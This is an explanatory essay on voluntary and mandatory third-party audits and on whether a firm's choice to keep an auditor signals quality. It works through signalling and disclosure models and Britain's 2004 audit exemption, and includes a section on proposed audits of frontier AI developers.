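# Voluntary and mandatory third-party audits, and whether keeping an auditor signals quality

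## What a third-party audit is and why some are compulsory

A third-party audit is an examination of a firm's claims or practices by an outside body that reports a conclusion others can rely on. The most familiar kind is the yearly audit of a company's financial statements, but outside bodies also audit factories for pollution, hiring software for bias and, more recently, artificial intelligence developers for the safety of their systems. Some audits are voluntary, while others are compulsory under an audit mandate, which is a legal duty to have one. Legislatures change who must be audited fairly often, imposing mandates after scandals and later granting an exemption to firms below a size threshold.

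When audits are voluntary, an outsider may learn something from a firm's choice to have one as well as from the auditor's report, because firms know things about themselves that outsiders do not. Suppose two firms are free to skip their audit and only one does. The firm that skipped it may have something to hide, or it may simply not need a bank loan. A law that requires both firms to buy an audit removes the choice, so outsiders can no longer infer anything from it.

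### The parties and the opinion

ICAEW's *three party relationship*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales, lists three parties to an audit: a responsible party (the firm), a practitioner (the auditor) and the users who rely on the report. The users may be lenders or shareholders, or people whom nobody can identify at the start, as when a firm plans to put the report on its website. The auditor also needs criteria to measure the firm against, which for company accounts are the accounting rules. The *2009 Auditing Handbook A005 Glossary* (2009) includes them in its definition of an assurance engagement, in which the auditor evaluates a subject matter "against criteria" and states a conclusion meant to raise the users' confidence in the result.

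The auditor's conclusion takes one of a few standard forms. In the United States, these are set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Under PCAOB's *AS 3101*, an auditor gives an unqualified, or clean, opinion after concluding that the statements are fair in all material respects under the accounting rules. *AS 3105* (2017) covers the other forms. A qualified opinion means that the statements are fair except for a matter that the auditor describes. An adverse opinion means that they are not fair. An auditor who disclaims gives no opinion, usually because there is too little evidence, and ordinarily should disclaim when the client has significantly restricted the work. All three are bad news for the firm, but only an adverse opinion means that the auditor has concluded the accounts as a whole are wrong.

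A clean audit opinion provides less assurance than many readers think. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which draws on other industries' experience to propose audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues describe a lasting gap between the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud and the more limited responsibility that auditors accept.

Either the firm or the users can hire the auditor. When the audited firm chooses and pays, the arrangement is called client-pays, and its weakness is that the auditor's income depends on the party it is judging. The standard reply is that an auditor with many clients has more to lose from a damaged reputation than it can gain by pleasing one of them. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021) credit this argument to the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*. By the same reasoning, an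 auditor that depends on a few large clients is poorly placed to resist them, and Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples.

### Assurance and signal

An audit can change an outsider's opinion of a firm in two ways. Suppose two small furniture makers, A and B, borrow from the same bank. While the law requires audits, the bank receives a clean opinion on each firm and trusts both sets of accounts somewhat more. That added confidence, which comes from the auditor's checking, is called assurance. Then the government exempts small firms, and A hires its auditor again but B does not. The auditor checks A's books no more closely than it did the year before, so A offers the same assurance. But the bank may think better of A because A chose an audit it could have refused. The signal is what outsiders infer from a firm's choice to have an audit, apart from what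 the auditor finds.

When Firm B drops its audit, the bank loses the auditor's check on B's accounts and also sees that B chose to give up the audit. If B's loan then becomes more expensive, B's case alone does not show which of the two was responsible. Firm A is more informative because a change in how lenders treat it cannot come from a change in assurance. Clive Lennox and Jeff Pittman's study of a British exemption, *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (2011), focuses on firms in A's position. Whether A deserves the bank's better opinion depends on why B dropped its audit and on what an audit costs each firm.

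### The case for a mandate and the case against

The main economic argument for making audits compulsory is that reliable information about firms is a public good, meaning that it is hard to stop people from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. In ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, an article for accountants in Singapore, Lennox compares it to street lighting. A prospective shareholder can read a company's audited accounts without paying any of the auditor's fee. But when the company decides whether to hire an auditor, it weighs the fee against its own benefit and ignores the reader's. If every company does this, there will be fewer audits than society would want.

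Besides creditors, *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* (2013), a study of British companies, names employees and the government among those who benefit from audits in ways the company doesn't fully consider. It also records an old British justification for compulsory audits, that companies should have their accounts audited in return for limited liability. Limited liability lets owners leave a failed company's debts unpaid, so part of the loss falls on others.

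The same reasoning applies even more strongly to physical harm than to losses. A lender who distrusts an unaudited firm can refuse the loan or charge more for it, which gives the firm a reason to hire an auditor voluntarily. The neighbours of a polluting factory have no similar way to put pressure on its owner. The owner can ignore the harm they suffer, and an audit that exposed it would bring the owner mostly trouble. Voluntary audits are therefore least likely where the people at risk have no dealings with the firm.

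Another argument for compulsory audits starts from the view, reported by Bourveau and colleagues, that an audit is a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot easily judge its value even after paying for it. Buyers who cannot tell careful work from careless work may be unwilling to pay for either. However, this is at least as much a reason to supervise auditors as to require firms to hire one.

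One argument against a mandate is its cost, which weighs most on small firms. *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* also points out that the people who rely on a small private company's accounts tend to be few and close to the company, so they can ask it for information directly. Lennox accepts the public-good argument in general but thinks it fails where few people benefit without paying. Exemptions follow this logic. Under a 2011 Singaporean proposal that he describes, a private company could skip its audit if it met two of three conditions: revenue of up to S$10 million, assets of up to S$10 million, and up to 50 employees.

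Audit laws can also raise costs for organisations they don't cover. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules for audits of US listed companies, private companies cut their use of accountant-attested reports in bank financing by 12 percent, and the increases in nonprofits' audit fees more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone*.

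Lennox finds another objection "more subtle and therefore more interesting". When the law compels both furniture makers to hire an auditor, the bank can no longer tell which of them would have done so anyway, so the mandate suppresses the signal. How much this matters is an empirical question, because the mandate also produces assurance about the firms that would have gone without an audit. The signal was worth something only if somebody was acting on it, and the trade is a bad one only if the lost signal was worth more than the assurance gained.

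### Audits before the law required them

Firms have chosen to be audited when no law required it, so outsiders may be able to learn something from that choice. *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* cites work by Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman that traces voluntary audits of British businesses to the fourteenth century, some 500 years before any statute required them. In their account, Britain's first mandate, in the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, codified what was already common practice.

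The United States began requiring audits later. The Securities Act of 1933 required audited prospectuses, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which within months required audited annual reports from companies listed on stock exchanges. By the economist George Benston's count, 82 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had audits in 1926. For the same year, Chee Chow counted audits at 79 percent of companies on that exchange but only 48 percent of those trading over the counter, outside any exchange.

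Bourveau and colleagues assembled a much larger record by running text recognition on the annual reports of 1,528 companies. Fewer than 30 percent had an auditor in 1900, and about 80 percent had one in 1933. The share kept rising after the mandate, but after adjusting for the decades-long upward trend, the researchers found an increase of 4 to 6 percentage points around 1934. Some of the audits in 1933 were not freely chosen, because the New York Stock Exchange had been asking companies that sought a listing to commit to yearly audits since April 1932, so the 1926 figures are better evidence of voluntary demand.

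Companies that hired an auditor only when the SEC required it were about as large and as profitable as those that had done so earlier, but their shares traded less readily and they were more likely to pay dividends. Companies that never hired an auditor were larger and more profitable than both groups. Bourveau and colleagues suspect that audits were more useful to companies whose shareholders traded often than to those whose shareholders held on for the income. Size and profit are crude measures of quality, but an investor in 1930 who took a missing audit as proof of a weak company would often have been wrong.

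Companies that had to hire an auditor because of the mandate saw no significant change in their market value or in how easily their shares traded, relative to companies that already had auditors. This comparison would miss an increase in trust across all companies, but the researchers think such an increase is unlikely because shares in the unregulated over-the-counter market followed similar trends. In the published version of the study, *Public company auditing around the securities exchange act* (2025), they conclude that regulation seems mostly to have codified existing practice.

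Other evidence is more favorable to the 1934 act. In *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*, Zhao, Li and Xu grouped companies on the New York exchange by how much they had disclosed voluntarily, and found that share price volatility fell more after the act among those that had disclosed little. They studied compulsory disclosure as a whole rather than the audit, so both results can be true. Together, the results suggest that requiring companies to publish information mattered more in 1934 than requiring an auditor to sign it.

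### What repeal lets researchers see

When every company must have an audit, researchers have no unaudited companies to compare with audited ones and can't tell which companies would choose an audit. Once the requirement is repealed, they can follow the same companies from the last compulsory year into the first voluntary one and split them into keepers, which stay audited after an exemption, and droppers, which stop. The data available depend largely on whether exempt companies must still publish accounts. When Canada lifted its mandate for large private companies in 1994, it also stopped requiring them to publish accounts, which left researchers with postal surveys. In one survey of 204 finance chiefs, 73 percent said their company had kept the audit, most importantly because lenders required it. Britain still required exempt companies to file accounts, so researchers there could study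 thousands of companies from public records.

The usual tool for such comparisons is difference-in-differences, which sets the change over time in an affected group against the change in an unaffected one. Wilse-Samson, in *Difference-in-Differences*, gives the basic formula, which in words is:

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (unaffected group after − unaffected group before)

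If the credit scores of newly exempt companies rise by three points while those of other companies rise by one, the estimated effect of the exemption is two points. The same calculation can be used to estimate the effect of a new mandate. Bourveau and colleagues compared audit rates in companies covered by the SEC's mandate with rates in companies trading over the counter, which were not covered. The rate rose by 5.7 percentage points more in the covered group. When railroads and other transport companies served as the unaffected group, the difference was 7.9 points. Neither difference was statistically significant.

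The comparison relies on an assumption called parallel trends, which is that the two groups' average outcomes would have changed by the same amount without the change in law. This is a strong assumption when firms choose their own group, as they do when they decide whether to keep or drop the audit. An owner who expects a bad year may drop the audit to save money, and the company's credit score will then fall for reasons unrelated to the audit. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out which kinds of self-selection are compatible with the assumption. The more freely firms can choose based on what they know, the more a researcher must assume about how outcomes change over time.

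Researchers can partly check this assumption. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, recommends plotting the groups' outcomes over time, asking whether the data could have revealed a divergence before the change, and reporting how far the conclusion would hold if the assumption were somewhat wrong. Researchers can also compare all the companies that an exemption covers with companies just above the size threshold. This avoids grouping companies by their own choice to keep or drop the audit, but it measures the rule's effect on all exempt companies together, so it provides little evidence about whether keeping an auditor signals quality.

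### How an audit of an AI developer differs

Audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, take their form from financial audits but examine different things. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine a company's safety and security practices: how it guards against misuse of its models in cyberattacks or weapons development, unintended behaviour by its systems, theft of its models, and harms such as users' emotional dependence. They want auditors to examine how the company makes decisions as well as its products. Financial accounts cover a completed year, but an AI system keeps changing, so a sound conclusion about it can become misleading within days or weeks.

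The criteria for auditing AI are also new. Accountants had textbooks and professional conventions before the SEC existed, whereas Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria existed for auditing frontier AI. Under a recent American agreement, an auditor may be hired a month before there are standards for the controls it is to assess. KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that includes an independent external auditor. In December the companies agreed to hire that auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*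 (2026).

The largest difference is who gets hurt. False accounts mostly hurt a company's lenders, investors and employees. A hospital that criminals attack with the help of an AI model may never have bought anything from the model's developer. Like the factory's neighbours, it has no loan or purchase to withhold, which is one reason several jurisdictions have turned to legislation. Brundage and colleagues still expect some customers and insurers to reward developers for accepting audits, but they warn that if only some developers take part, the careful ones will bear the cost while the public remains exposed to the least careful.

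## How choosing to be audited can reveal a firm's quality

The bank that lends to the two furniture makers cannot see either firm's type, meaning its underlying quality or risk. The bank can learn about a firm's type from its choice to hire an auditor only if good and bad firms would choose differently. Bad firms want cheap credit too, so they will copy the good ones whenever that is profitable.

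### When copying a good firm doesn't pay

Suppose a firm gains an amount B, perhaps through cheaper loans, if outsiders believe it is good instead of bad. An audit costs c. It always clears a good firm, and it exposes a bad one with probability d. A bad firm that the audit exposes gains nothing and also pays a penalty F, such as a fine. Suppose too that outsiders take every firm with a clean audit to be good and every firm without one to be bad. A good firm then buys an audit if

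c ≤ B

A bad firm gains B only if the audit misses its faults, which happens with probability 1 − d. It stays away if

(1 − d)B − dF < c

When both conditions hold, firms of different quality choose differently, so outsiders can tell them apart. This is called separation. In pooling, all firms make the same choice, so outsiders learn nothing about quality from the choice.

Suppose passing an audit is worth £10,000 to a firm (B) and the audit fee is £5,000 (c). A good firm gains £5,000 by hiring an auditor. A bad firm, which the audit catches with probability d, expects to gain £10,000 × (1 − d) before the fee. If there is no penalty for being caught, this is less than the fee only when d is above 1/2. With a £5,000 penalty, d need only be above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the bad firm expects to gain £6,667 from passing and lose £1,667 in penalties, which leaves £5,000, just enough to cover the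 fee.

The two conditions also limit the fee, which must be high enough to deter bad firms but low enough for good firms to pay. The gap between those limits is d(B + F). If an audit catches only one bad firm in five and there is no penalty, fees between £8,000 and £10,000 separate good firms from bad ones. A weak audit can therefore still distinguish them if it is expensive, but good firms then pay most of their gain to the auditor.

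If the audit detects nothing, with d and F both zero, both types gain the same amount from it, B − c. Both buy an audit if the fee is below £10,000 and neither does if it is above, so no fee can separate them.

However, good and bad firms may differ in what they gain from an audit and what they pay for it. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, talented workers buy more schooling because it costs them less, so employers can infer talent from schooling even if it teaches nothing. An audit could work the same way if an auditor charged £5,000 to check a good firm's tidy books and £12,000 to check a bad firm's messy ones. Differences in what firms gain can also separate them, though not always by quality. If only firms that need loans buy audits, an audit reveals that a firm needs a loan. If bad firms have more to gain than good ones and the checks are lax, bad firms may be more likely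 to buy audits, as happened with some privacy seals for websites.

In the middle case between separation and pooling, only some bad firms buy audits. Suppose half of all firms are good, d is 0.4 and there is no penalty. A bad firm now profits from copying good firms as long as outsiders trust every clean audit, but a clean audit is worth less as more bad firms copy. If the gain from a reputation is proportional to the probability that the firm is good, a bad firm does equally well with or without an audit when a third of bad firms buy one. A firm with a clean audit is then good with probability 83 percent.

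### What outsiders can infer from imperfect sorting

Real firms don't divide this neatly by risk, because a low-risk firm may not need a loan and a high-risk firm may have a bank that insists on an audit. Suppose 100 low-risk firms and 100 high-risk firms become exempt, and 80 of the low-risk firms and 54 of the high-risk firms keep the audit.

| | Keep the audit | Drop the audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
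| Low-risk firms | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| High-risk firms | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| Total | 134 | 66 | 200 |
| Share that is low-risk | 60% | 30% | 50% |

The last row applies Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a type once an outsider has seen the firm's choice. For keepers it is

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.54) = 0.40 / 0.67 ≈ 0.60

The same calculation for droppers gives 0.10 / 0.33, or about 0.30. A bank that knew only these firms' choices should raise its estimate by about 10 percentage points for a keeper and lower it by about 20 for a dropper.

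Droppers' reputations change twice as much as keepers' because there are half as many droppers. The exemption has not changed any firm's risk, so low-risk firms must still make up 50 percent of all 200, and the total gain among keepers must equal the total loss among droppers. If 95 percent of low-risk firms and 85 percent of high-risk firms kept the audit, keepers would gain less than 3 points while droppers lost 25. When most firms keep the audit, a small reward for keepers is therefore weak evidence against signalling. In Britain, *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* found upgrades for keepers and downgrades for droppers, though the downgrades also reflect the loss of the assurance an audit provides.

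Twenty of the 66 firms that drop the audit in the example are low-risk, but lenders will judge them by the group as a whole. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim study this effect in markets for certified goods. Certification gets the better goods to the buyers who value them most, but it lowers the average quality of uncertified goods and can drive some high-quality producers out of the market. As a result, a costly certificate can leave the market worse off overall, even though it gives buyers better information.

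### How hard the auditor looks

So far d has been a fixed number, but auditors decide how much work to do. Melumad and Thoman (1990), in *On Auditors and the Courts in an Adverse Selection Setting*, build that decision into a model of lending in which the lender cannot observe how likely a borrower is to go bankrupt. The auditor chooses her effort and her report, and either the lender or the borrower can sue her if they doubt the report. Higher damages improve the lender's information about the borrower's risk and bring the cost of borrowing closer to what it would be if the lender had full information. Melumad and Thoman conclude that courts may have reason to make auditors pay damages that exceed the actual losses.

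Damages equal to the loss could be too low to make an auditor careful. Suppose careful work costs an auditor an extra £2,000, and a careless audit has a one in ten chance of ending in a successful lawsuit. Being careful saves the auditor money on average only if the damages exceed £20,000. If the lender lost £15,000 and the court awards that amount, the auditor does better to be careless.

The penalty F deters a bad firm directly, while damages against the auditor deter it by raising d. Those damages may also raise the audit fee, because careful work takes longer and auditors will want to recover the cost of lawsuits. If c rises above B, good firms stop buying audits too.

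The way a firm pays its auditor also affects what the audit reveals. Thoman (1990), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Optimal Audit Contracts*, shows that some contracts shift the cost of signalling from low-risk firms to high-risk ones. For instance, if the fee rose after an unfavourable report, the increase would fall mainly on high-risk firms. But in some circumstances, informative audits are possible only if the law requires a fee that doesn't depend on the outcome. This is an argument for regulating the contract even where the audit is voluntary.

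Firms also choose among auditors. Companies about to sell shares nationally for the first time often replace a local auditor with a national one known for higher standards, and the banks managing the sale reportedly advise the switch because it brings a better price. Titman and Trueman (1984), in *The Informational Impact of Auditor Choice*, present a model that supports this advice. In the model, owners of more valuable firms choose higher-quality audits, and investors, knowing this, pay more for those firms' shares. Titman and Trueman's 1986 article, *Information quality and the valuation of new issues*, also applies this reasoning to the choice of investment bank.

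This kind of signal can survive an audit mandate, because firms that must hire an auditor can still choose which one, but it becomes easier to copy. Suppose the law requires every firm to buy at least a basic audit for £3,000, a stricter one costs £5,000, and outsiders assume that only bad firms choose the basic one. A bad firm then pays only £2,000 more to imitate a good one, instead of the full £5,000. With B still at £10,000 and no penalty, the stricter audit must catch more than 80 percent of bad firms to deter them, up from 50 percent without the mandate.

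The evidence on auditor choice only partly fits this theory. Firth and Smith, in *Auditor quality, corporate risk, and the valuation of new issues*, found that companies listing with an auditor from the Big Eight, then the largest accounting firms, had higher market valuations, as Titman and Trueman would expect. However, these companies also tended to be riskier, so choosing a large auditor was not a sign of safety. A risky company can still be valuable, and because its investors face more uncertainty, it may have more use for a trusted auditor.

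### Why silence can count against a firm

In another line of theory, buyers assume the worst about a firm that stays silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and may keep quiet, but he cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later at no cost. If he says a box holds at least six, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, since with seven he would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, she should conclude that the box is empty, so he does best to state the true number.

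The best sellers disclose first, which lowers the average among those who stay silent, so the next best disclose too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of information but cannot misreport them. Buyers assume that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. If a perfect audit cost nothing, every firm except perhaps the worst would volunteer for one.

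Because audits cost money, the unravelling stops partway. Suppose firms' values are spread evenly between zero and £100,000, and a perfect audit costs £10,000. If no firm has an audit, outsiders value each at the average, £50,000, so every firm worth more than £60,000 gains by buying one. The average value of the unaudited firms then falls to £30,000, and firms worth more than £40,000 buy audits too. The process continues until only firms worth less than £20,000 remain. Outsiders value these at £10,000 each, and none of them can gain enough from an audit to cover the fee. Four-fifths of firms end up with an audit, and outsiders can infer that a firm without one is worth less than £20,000, but not that it is worth nothing.

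The cost of the test also affects how strict it should be. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) compares the test a profit-maximising certifier would design with the one a regulator would choose to inform the market as much as possible. Under the certifier's design, some sellers get no information about their own quality, and the market learns only part of the truth. The regulator prefers a less precise test because more sellers take it, which sets off more unravelling. Outsiders can therefore learn less from a demanding audit that many firms avoid than from a milder one that most accept.

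Grossman says the argument needs cheap, checkable statements. When these cost too much and sellers have no other way to show quality, buyers treat all sellers alike, and good sellers lose out. A warranty can solve this problem if buyers can later see whether the product failed, as they can when a car breaks down. Like the penalty F, a warranty costs a bad seller more than a good one, because bad products fail more often.

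Milgrom also points out that buyers must be able to detect when a seller is withholding information. A firm could hire an auditor privately, dislike the conclusion and keep the report secret. A bank could not tell this firm from one that had never been audited, so it could not fairly assume the worst of either.

Outsiders must also draw the right conclusion when a firm discloses nothing, and often they don't. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, players who received information misjudged what it meant when the sender disclosed nothing, and senders generally took advantage. Receivers guessed better when shown how often senders with each quality score had disclosed. So a firm exempt from mandatory audits can safely drop its audit if its lenders don't notice or don't think about why. Much of Dranove and Jin's (2010) review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, covers why unravelling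 fails and whether governments should then compel disclosure.

### Who pays for the certificate

Having the audited firm pay puts the auditor's independence at risk, but Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, identify an advantage of this arrangement that is unrelated to the auditor's honesty. A seller's decision not to order a test suggests to buyers that he has something to conceal, whereas a buyer learns nothing by deciding not to order one herself.

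Their model has one seller, one buyer and an honest certifier who can reveal the good's quality. For example, a machine might be worth £100 to the buyer if it is good and £20 if it is bad. A good machine costs £50 to make and a bad one costs nothing. One machine in four is good, and testing costs the certifier nothing. If the seller pays, the certifier charges £50 and only a seller with a good machine buys the certificate. The buyer always knows what she is getting, every machine is sold, and the certifier keeps all the profit from the good ones.

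If the buyer pays for the test, the model predicts that some sellers will bluff. A seller with a good machine asks £60. A seller with a bad one asks £20 two times in three and bluffs by asking £60 the rest of the time. A machine priced at £60 is then equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer pays £20 to test it two times in three. Always testing would end the bluffing and make the tests pointless, while never testing would lead every bad seller to bluff. In one case in six overall, she catches a bluff and walks away from a machine she would have bought for £20.

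The odds are even at £60 because of how the certifier prices its tests. A buyer will pay most for a test when she is most unsure, so a profit-seeking certifier sets the price to keep her as unsure as possible. Even so, it earns an average of about £6.67 per machine when it sells tests to buyers, compared with £12.50 when it sells them to sellers. Stahl and Strausz conclude that certifiers will usually prefer to sell to sellers and that the market is better off when they do. Subsidising the price of tests can reverse the second conclusion, and they think this helps explain the value of consumer organisations that test products and sell the results to the public.

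The model assumes that certifiers are neither corrupt nor pliable, so its result doesn't show that client-pays works well in practice. Stahl and Strausz argue that switching to payment by users makes sense only if capture, the loss of the certifier's independence, is significantly worse when sellers pay. They also limit their findings to voluntary certification. When the law requires every seller to buy a certificate, a missing one no longer reflects a seller's decision, so the advantage they identify disappears, but the auditor still depends on its client.

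### Why the best firms may stay away

In all these models, a firm without an audit is low-quality. That may not hold if outsiders have other information about quality. *Too Cool for School* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 1998) describes countersignalling, in which middling types send the signal to avoid looking bad and the best types show confidence by not sending it.

Their example is a job interview. Candidates are equally likely to have low, medium or high productivity, worth 100, 600 or 900 to the employer. Medium and high candidates had good school grades and can mention them at no cost, while a low candidate would have to lie, at an expected cost of 600. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who always recommends high candidates, never recommends low ones, and recommends medium ones half the time. Suppose the employer believes that only medium candidates mention their grades:

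- A low candidate who lies gains 600, loses 600 and ends with nothing. Silence is worth 100.
- A medium candidate who mentions the grades gets 600. Silence brings 900 with a good recommendation and 100 with a bad one, an average of 500.
- A high candidate who mentions the grades also gets 600. Silence brings 900, because the good recommendation is certain.

Each type does best by acting as the employer expects, so the employer's belief is correct. This pattern breaks down if the signal costs more than 100, which is too expensive for medium candidates. They stop sending it, so staying silent no longer distinguishes the best candidates from them. The higher cost can therefore lead the best candidates to start signalling. Feltovich and colleagues also ran a laboratory game based on this idea. Many high types learned to countersignal when outside information was available, but almost none did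 without it.

A well-known company with, for example, a long record of repaid loans can skip an audit without much fear that a bank will mistake it for a bad company, but a lesser-known company cannot take that risk. This might help explain why, among the early American companies that Bourveau and colleagues studied, those that never hired an auditor were larger and more profitable than the rest. But those companies may have gone without an auditor because they had little use for one, not because they wanted to signal confidence.

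Restaurant hygiene offers a clearer case because researchers can see a restaurant's quality even when its owner doesn't advertise it. In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary grade cards. Inspections remained compulsory and their details still went online, but each restaurant could decide whether to display its letter grade, according to the American Economic Association. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that only 58 percent of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse grades generally disclosed less, as unravelling predicts. Among those with an A, however, the better restaurants disclosed less often than the weaker ones. After considering other explanations, the researchers judged that a mixture of signalling and countersignalling fit best.

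Some of the cleanest restaurants in the county didn't post their grades, so a diner who took a missing grade as proof of a dirty kitchen would have misjudged them. *False Modesty*, a paper on why advertising good news can look bad, notes that such silence has led many communities to make disclosure compulsory. This spares diners the guesswork, but it relies on an inspector having already measured the restaurants' quality. Compulsion works less well for an audit that misses many bad firms.

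### When every firm has an audit

A mandate forces firms to pool, but they can also pool voluntarily. In the earlier example, where B is £10,000 and there is no penalty, suppose there are 100 good firms, 100 bad ones and an audit that catches 60 percent of the bad. At a fee of £5,000, only the good firms volunteer. They spend £500,000 in total, and outsiders can identify every firm's type. If a mandate requires all 200 firms to buy an audit, spending doubles to £1 million. The auditors expose 60 bad firms, but outsiders know less than they did before the mandate, because the other 40 pass along with the 100 good ones and a firm with a clean audit has only a 71 percent chance of being good.

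If the fee instead falls to £1,000 and audits remain voluntary, bad firms will also choose to be audited. Outsiders still assume that any firm without an audit is bad, and a clean report is now worth about £7,100. A bad firm has a 40 percent chance of getting one, which is enough to justify paying the fee. Because all 200 firms volunteer, the choice to have an audit doesn't help outsiders tell good firms from bad. They can still learn from the result, since a clean report means a 71 percent chance that the firm is good, as it did under the mandate.

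Firms may pool because the law requires an audit, or because every other firm volunteers for one and skipping it would raise suspicion. That suspicion can keep firms paying even for a certificate that reveals nothing. Stahl and Strausz describe a 1999 model by Alessandro Lizzeri in which a monopoly certifier earns the most by selling such a certificate. Sellers buy it because buyers would assume the worst of anyone without it. High voluntary take-up is therefore poor evidence that an audit is any good.

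A mandate looks better where few firms would volunteer. At a fee of £12,000, none of the 200 firms would buy an audit, since even a good firm gains only £10,000 from one, so outsiders would know only that half of the firms are bad. Requiring all 200 to buy one would still expose 60 bad firms, at a total cost of £2.4 million. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm those 60 firms would otherwise do, including to people the firms don't take into account.

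## Britain in 2004: credit scores of companies that kept or dropped the audit

From 1967 to 1994, every private company in Britain had to have a yearly audit. The government then began to exempt the smallest ones, starting with companies whose yearly sales were no more than £90,000. The largest extension of the exemption came on 30 January 2004, when the limits rose to £5.6 million in sales, £2.8 million in assets and 50 employees. That change exempted another 69,000 companies, according to BCR Publishing's *Higher audit threshold will not affect creditworthiness checks says Experian*.

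According to *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms*, a company qualified for the audit exemption if it met any two of the three limits, but in other descriptions of the rule it had to meet both the sales and asset limits. The companies in that study were below both, so they qualified either way. All had exceeded at least one of the old limits of £1 million in sales and £1.4 million in assets, so they had an audit in 2003 because the law required it. In 2004 they could choose whether to have one.

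### Companies with an audit in both years

In *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, Lennox and Pittman followed 5,139 small private companies from the last year audits were compulsory to the first year they were voluntary. In 2004, 3,440 of them (67 percent) kept the audit and 1,699 (33 percent) dropped it. Like Firm A, the furniture maker that rehired its auditor, the companies that kept the audit had an auditor in both years.

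The researchers used credit scores to measure outsiders' views because they saw problems in working out companies' interest rates from British data. The score, called QuiScore, estimates how likely a company is to go bankrupt within 12 months, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher scores mean safer companies. It has five bands: high risk (0 to 20), cautious (21 to 40), normal (41 to 60), stable (61 to 80) and secure (81 to 100) (Brasch, Eierle and Jarvis, 2022, *Research and development investments, development costs capitalization, and credit ratings*). The agency calculates scores from public information, without companies having to apply, and makes them available to banks and suppliers.

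Lennox and Pittman's averages were as follows.

| | Keepers | Droppers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in 2003 | 67.48 | 58.50 | 8.98 |
| Score in 2004 | 73.38 | 58.25 | 15.13 |
| Change | +5.90 | −0.25 | +6.15 |
| Distance from the sample average in 2003 | +2.97 | −6.01 | 8.98 |
| Distance from the sample average in 2004 | +5.00 | −10.13 | 15.13 |
| Change | +2.03 | −4.12 | +6.15 |

In both years, the average score was in the stable band for companies that kept the audit and in the normal band for those that dropped it. The upgrades and downgrades that Lennox and Pittman report come from the lower half of the table, which compares each company's score with the average for all 5,139 companies in the same year. On that measure, the companies that kept the audit improved by about two points and those that dropped it fell by about four.

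Some of these changes could have happened because the companies changed, since a company whose profits rose in 2004 would probably have earned a better score whether or not it kept its audit. In his article for ISCA, Lennox writes that the improvement among companies that kept the audit remained after the researchers controlled for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. They concluded that keeping the audit sent a good signal about a company's creditworthiness, and that companies that dropped it sent a bad signal and also lost the assurance an audit provides.

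Audit fees in 2003 suggest that the two groups already differed in how much they wanted an audit. Companies that later kept the audit paid an average of £5,680, while those that later dropped it paid £4,270. The difference remained highly significant after adjusting for company size and choice of audit firm. Lennox attributes it to unwilling companies keeping the cost of their compulsory audits as low as they could.

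If lower fees bought less work, mandatory audits provided less assurance about the companies that later dropped the audit than about those that kept it. Fees alone can't establish this, because an auditor may charge less for a simple company and be just as careful. *The Demand for Audit* partly addresses this problem by comparing fees with the predictions of a standard audit pricing model. Companies that paid more than predicted in 2003 were still more likely to keep the audit later.

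### How much did the keepers gain?

When researchers measure scores from the sample average, one group cannot fall without the other rising. The keepers' total gain has to equal the droppers' total loss:

3,440 × 2.03 ≈ 1,699 × 4.12 ≈ 7,000 points

In Lennox and Pittman's data, gains and losses would balance no matter what caused the scores to change, so the balance is not evidence of signalling. This is true even though gains and losses also balanced in the earlier example of 200 exempt firms, where the bank drew correct conclusions from each firm's choice.

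If the agency had taken 6.15 points off the score of every company that dropped its audit and left the other scores unchanged, the average for the whole sample would have fallen by 2.03 points. Each company that kept its audit would then have risen 2.03 points relative to that average, which is the upgrade that Lennox and Pittman found.

What the figures do establish is that the gap between the two groups widened by about six points. To divide those points into an upgrade and a downgrade, researchers need to know how scores would have changed without the exemption. If they would have risen by g points anyway, then

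keepers' upgrade = 5.90 − g

droppers' downgrade = 0.25 + g

The same data are compatible with very different divisions.

| Rise that would have happened anyway (g) | Effect on keepers | Effect on droppers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.90 | −0.25 |
| 2 | +3.90 | −2.25 |
| 3.87 | +2.03 | −4.12 |
| 5.90 | 0 | −6.15 |

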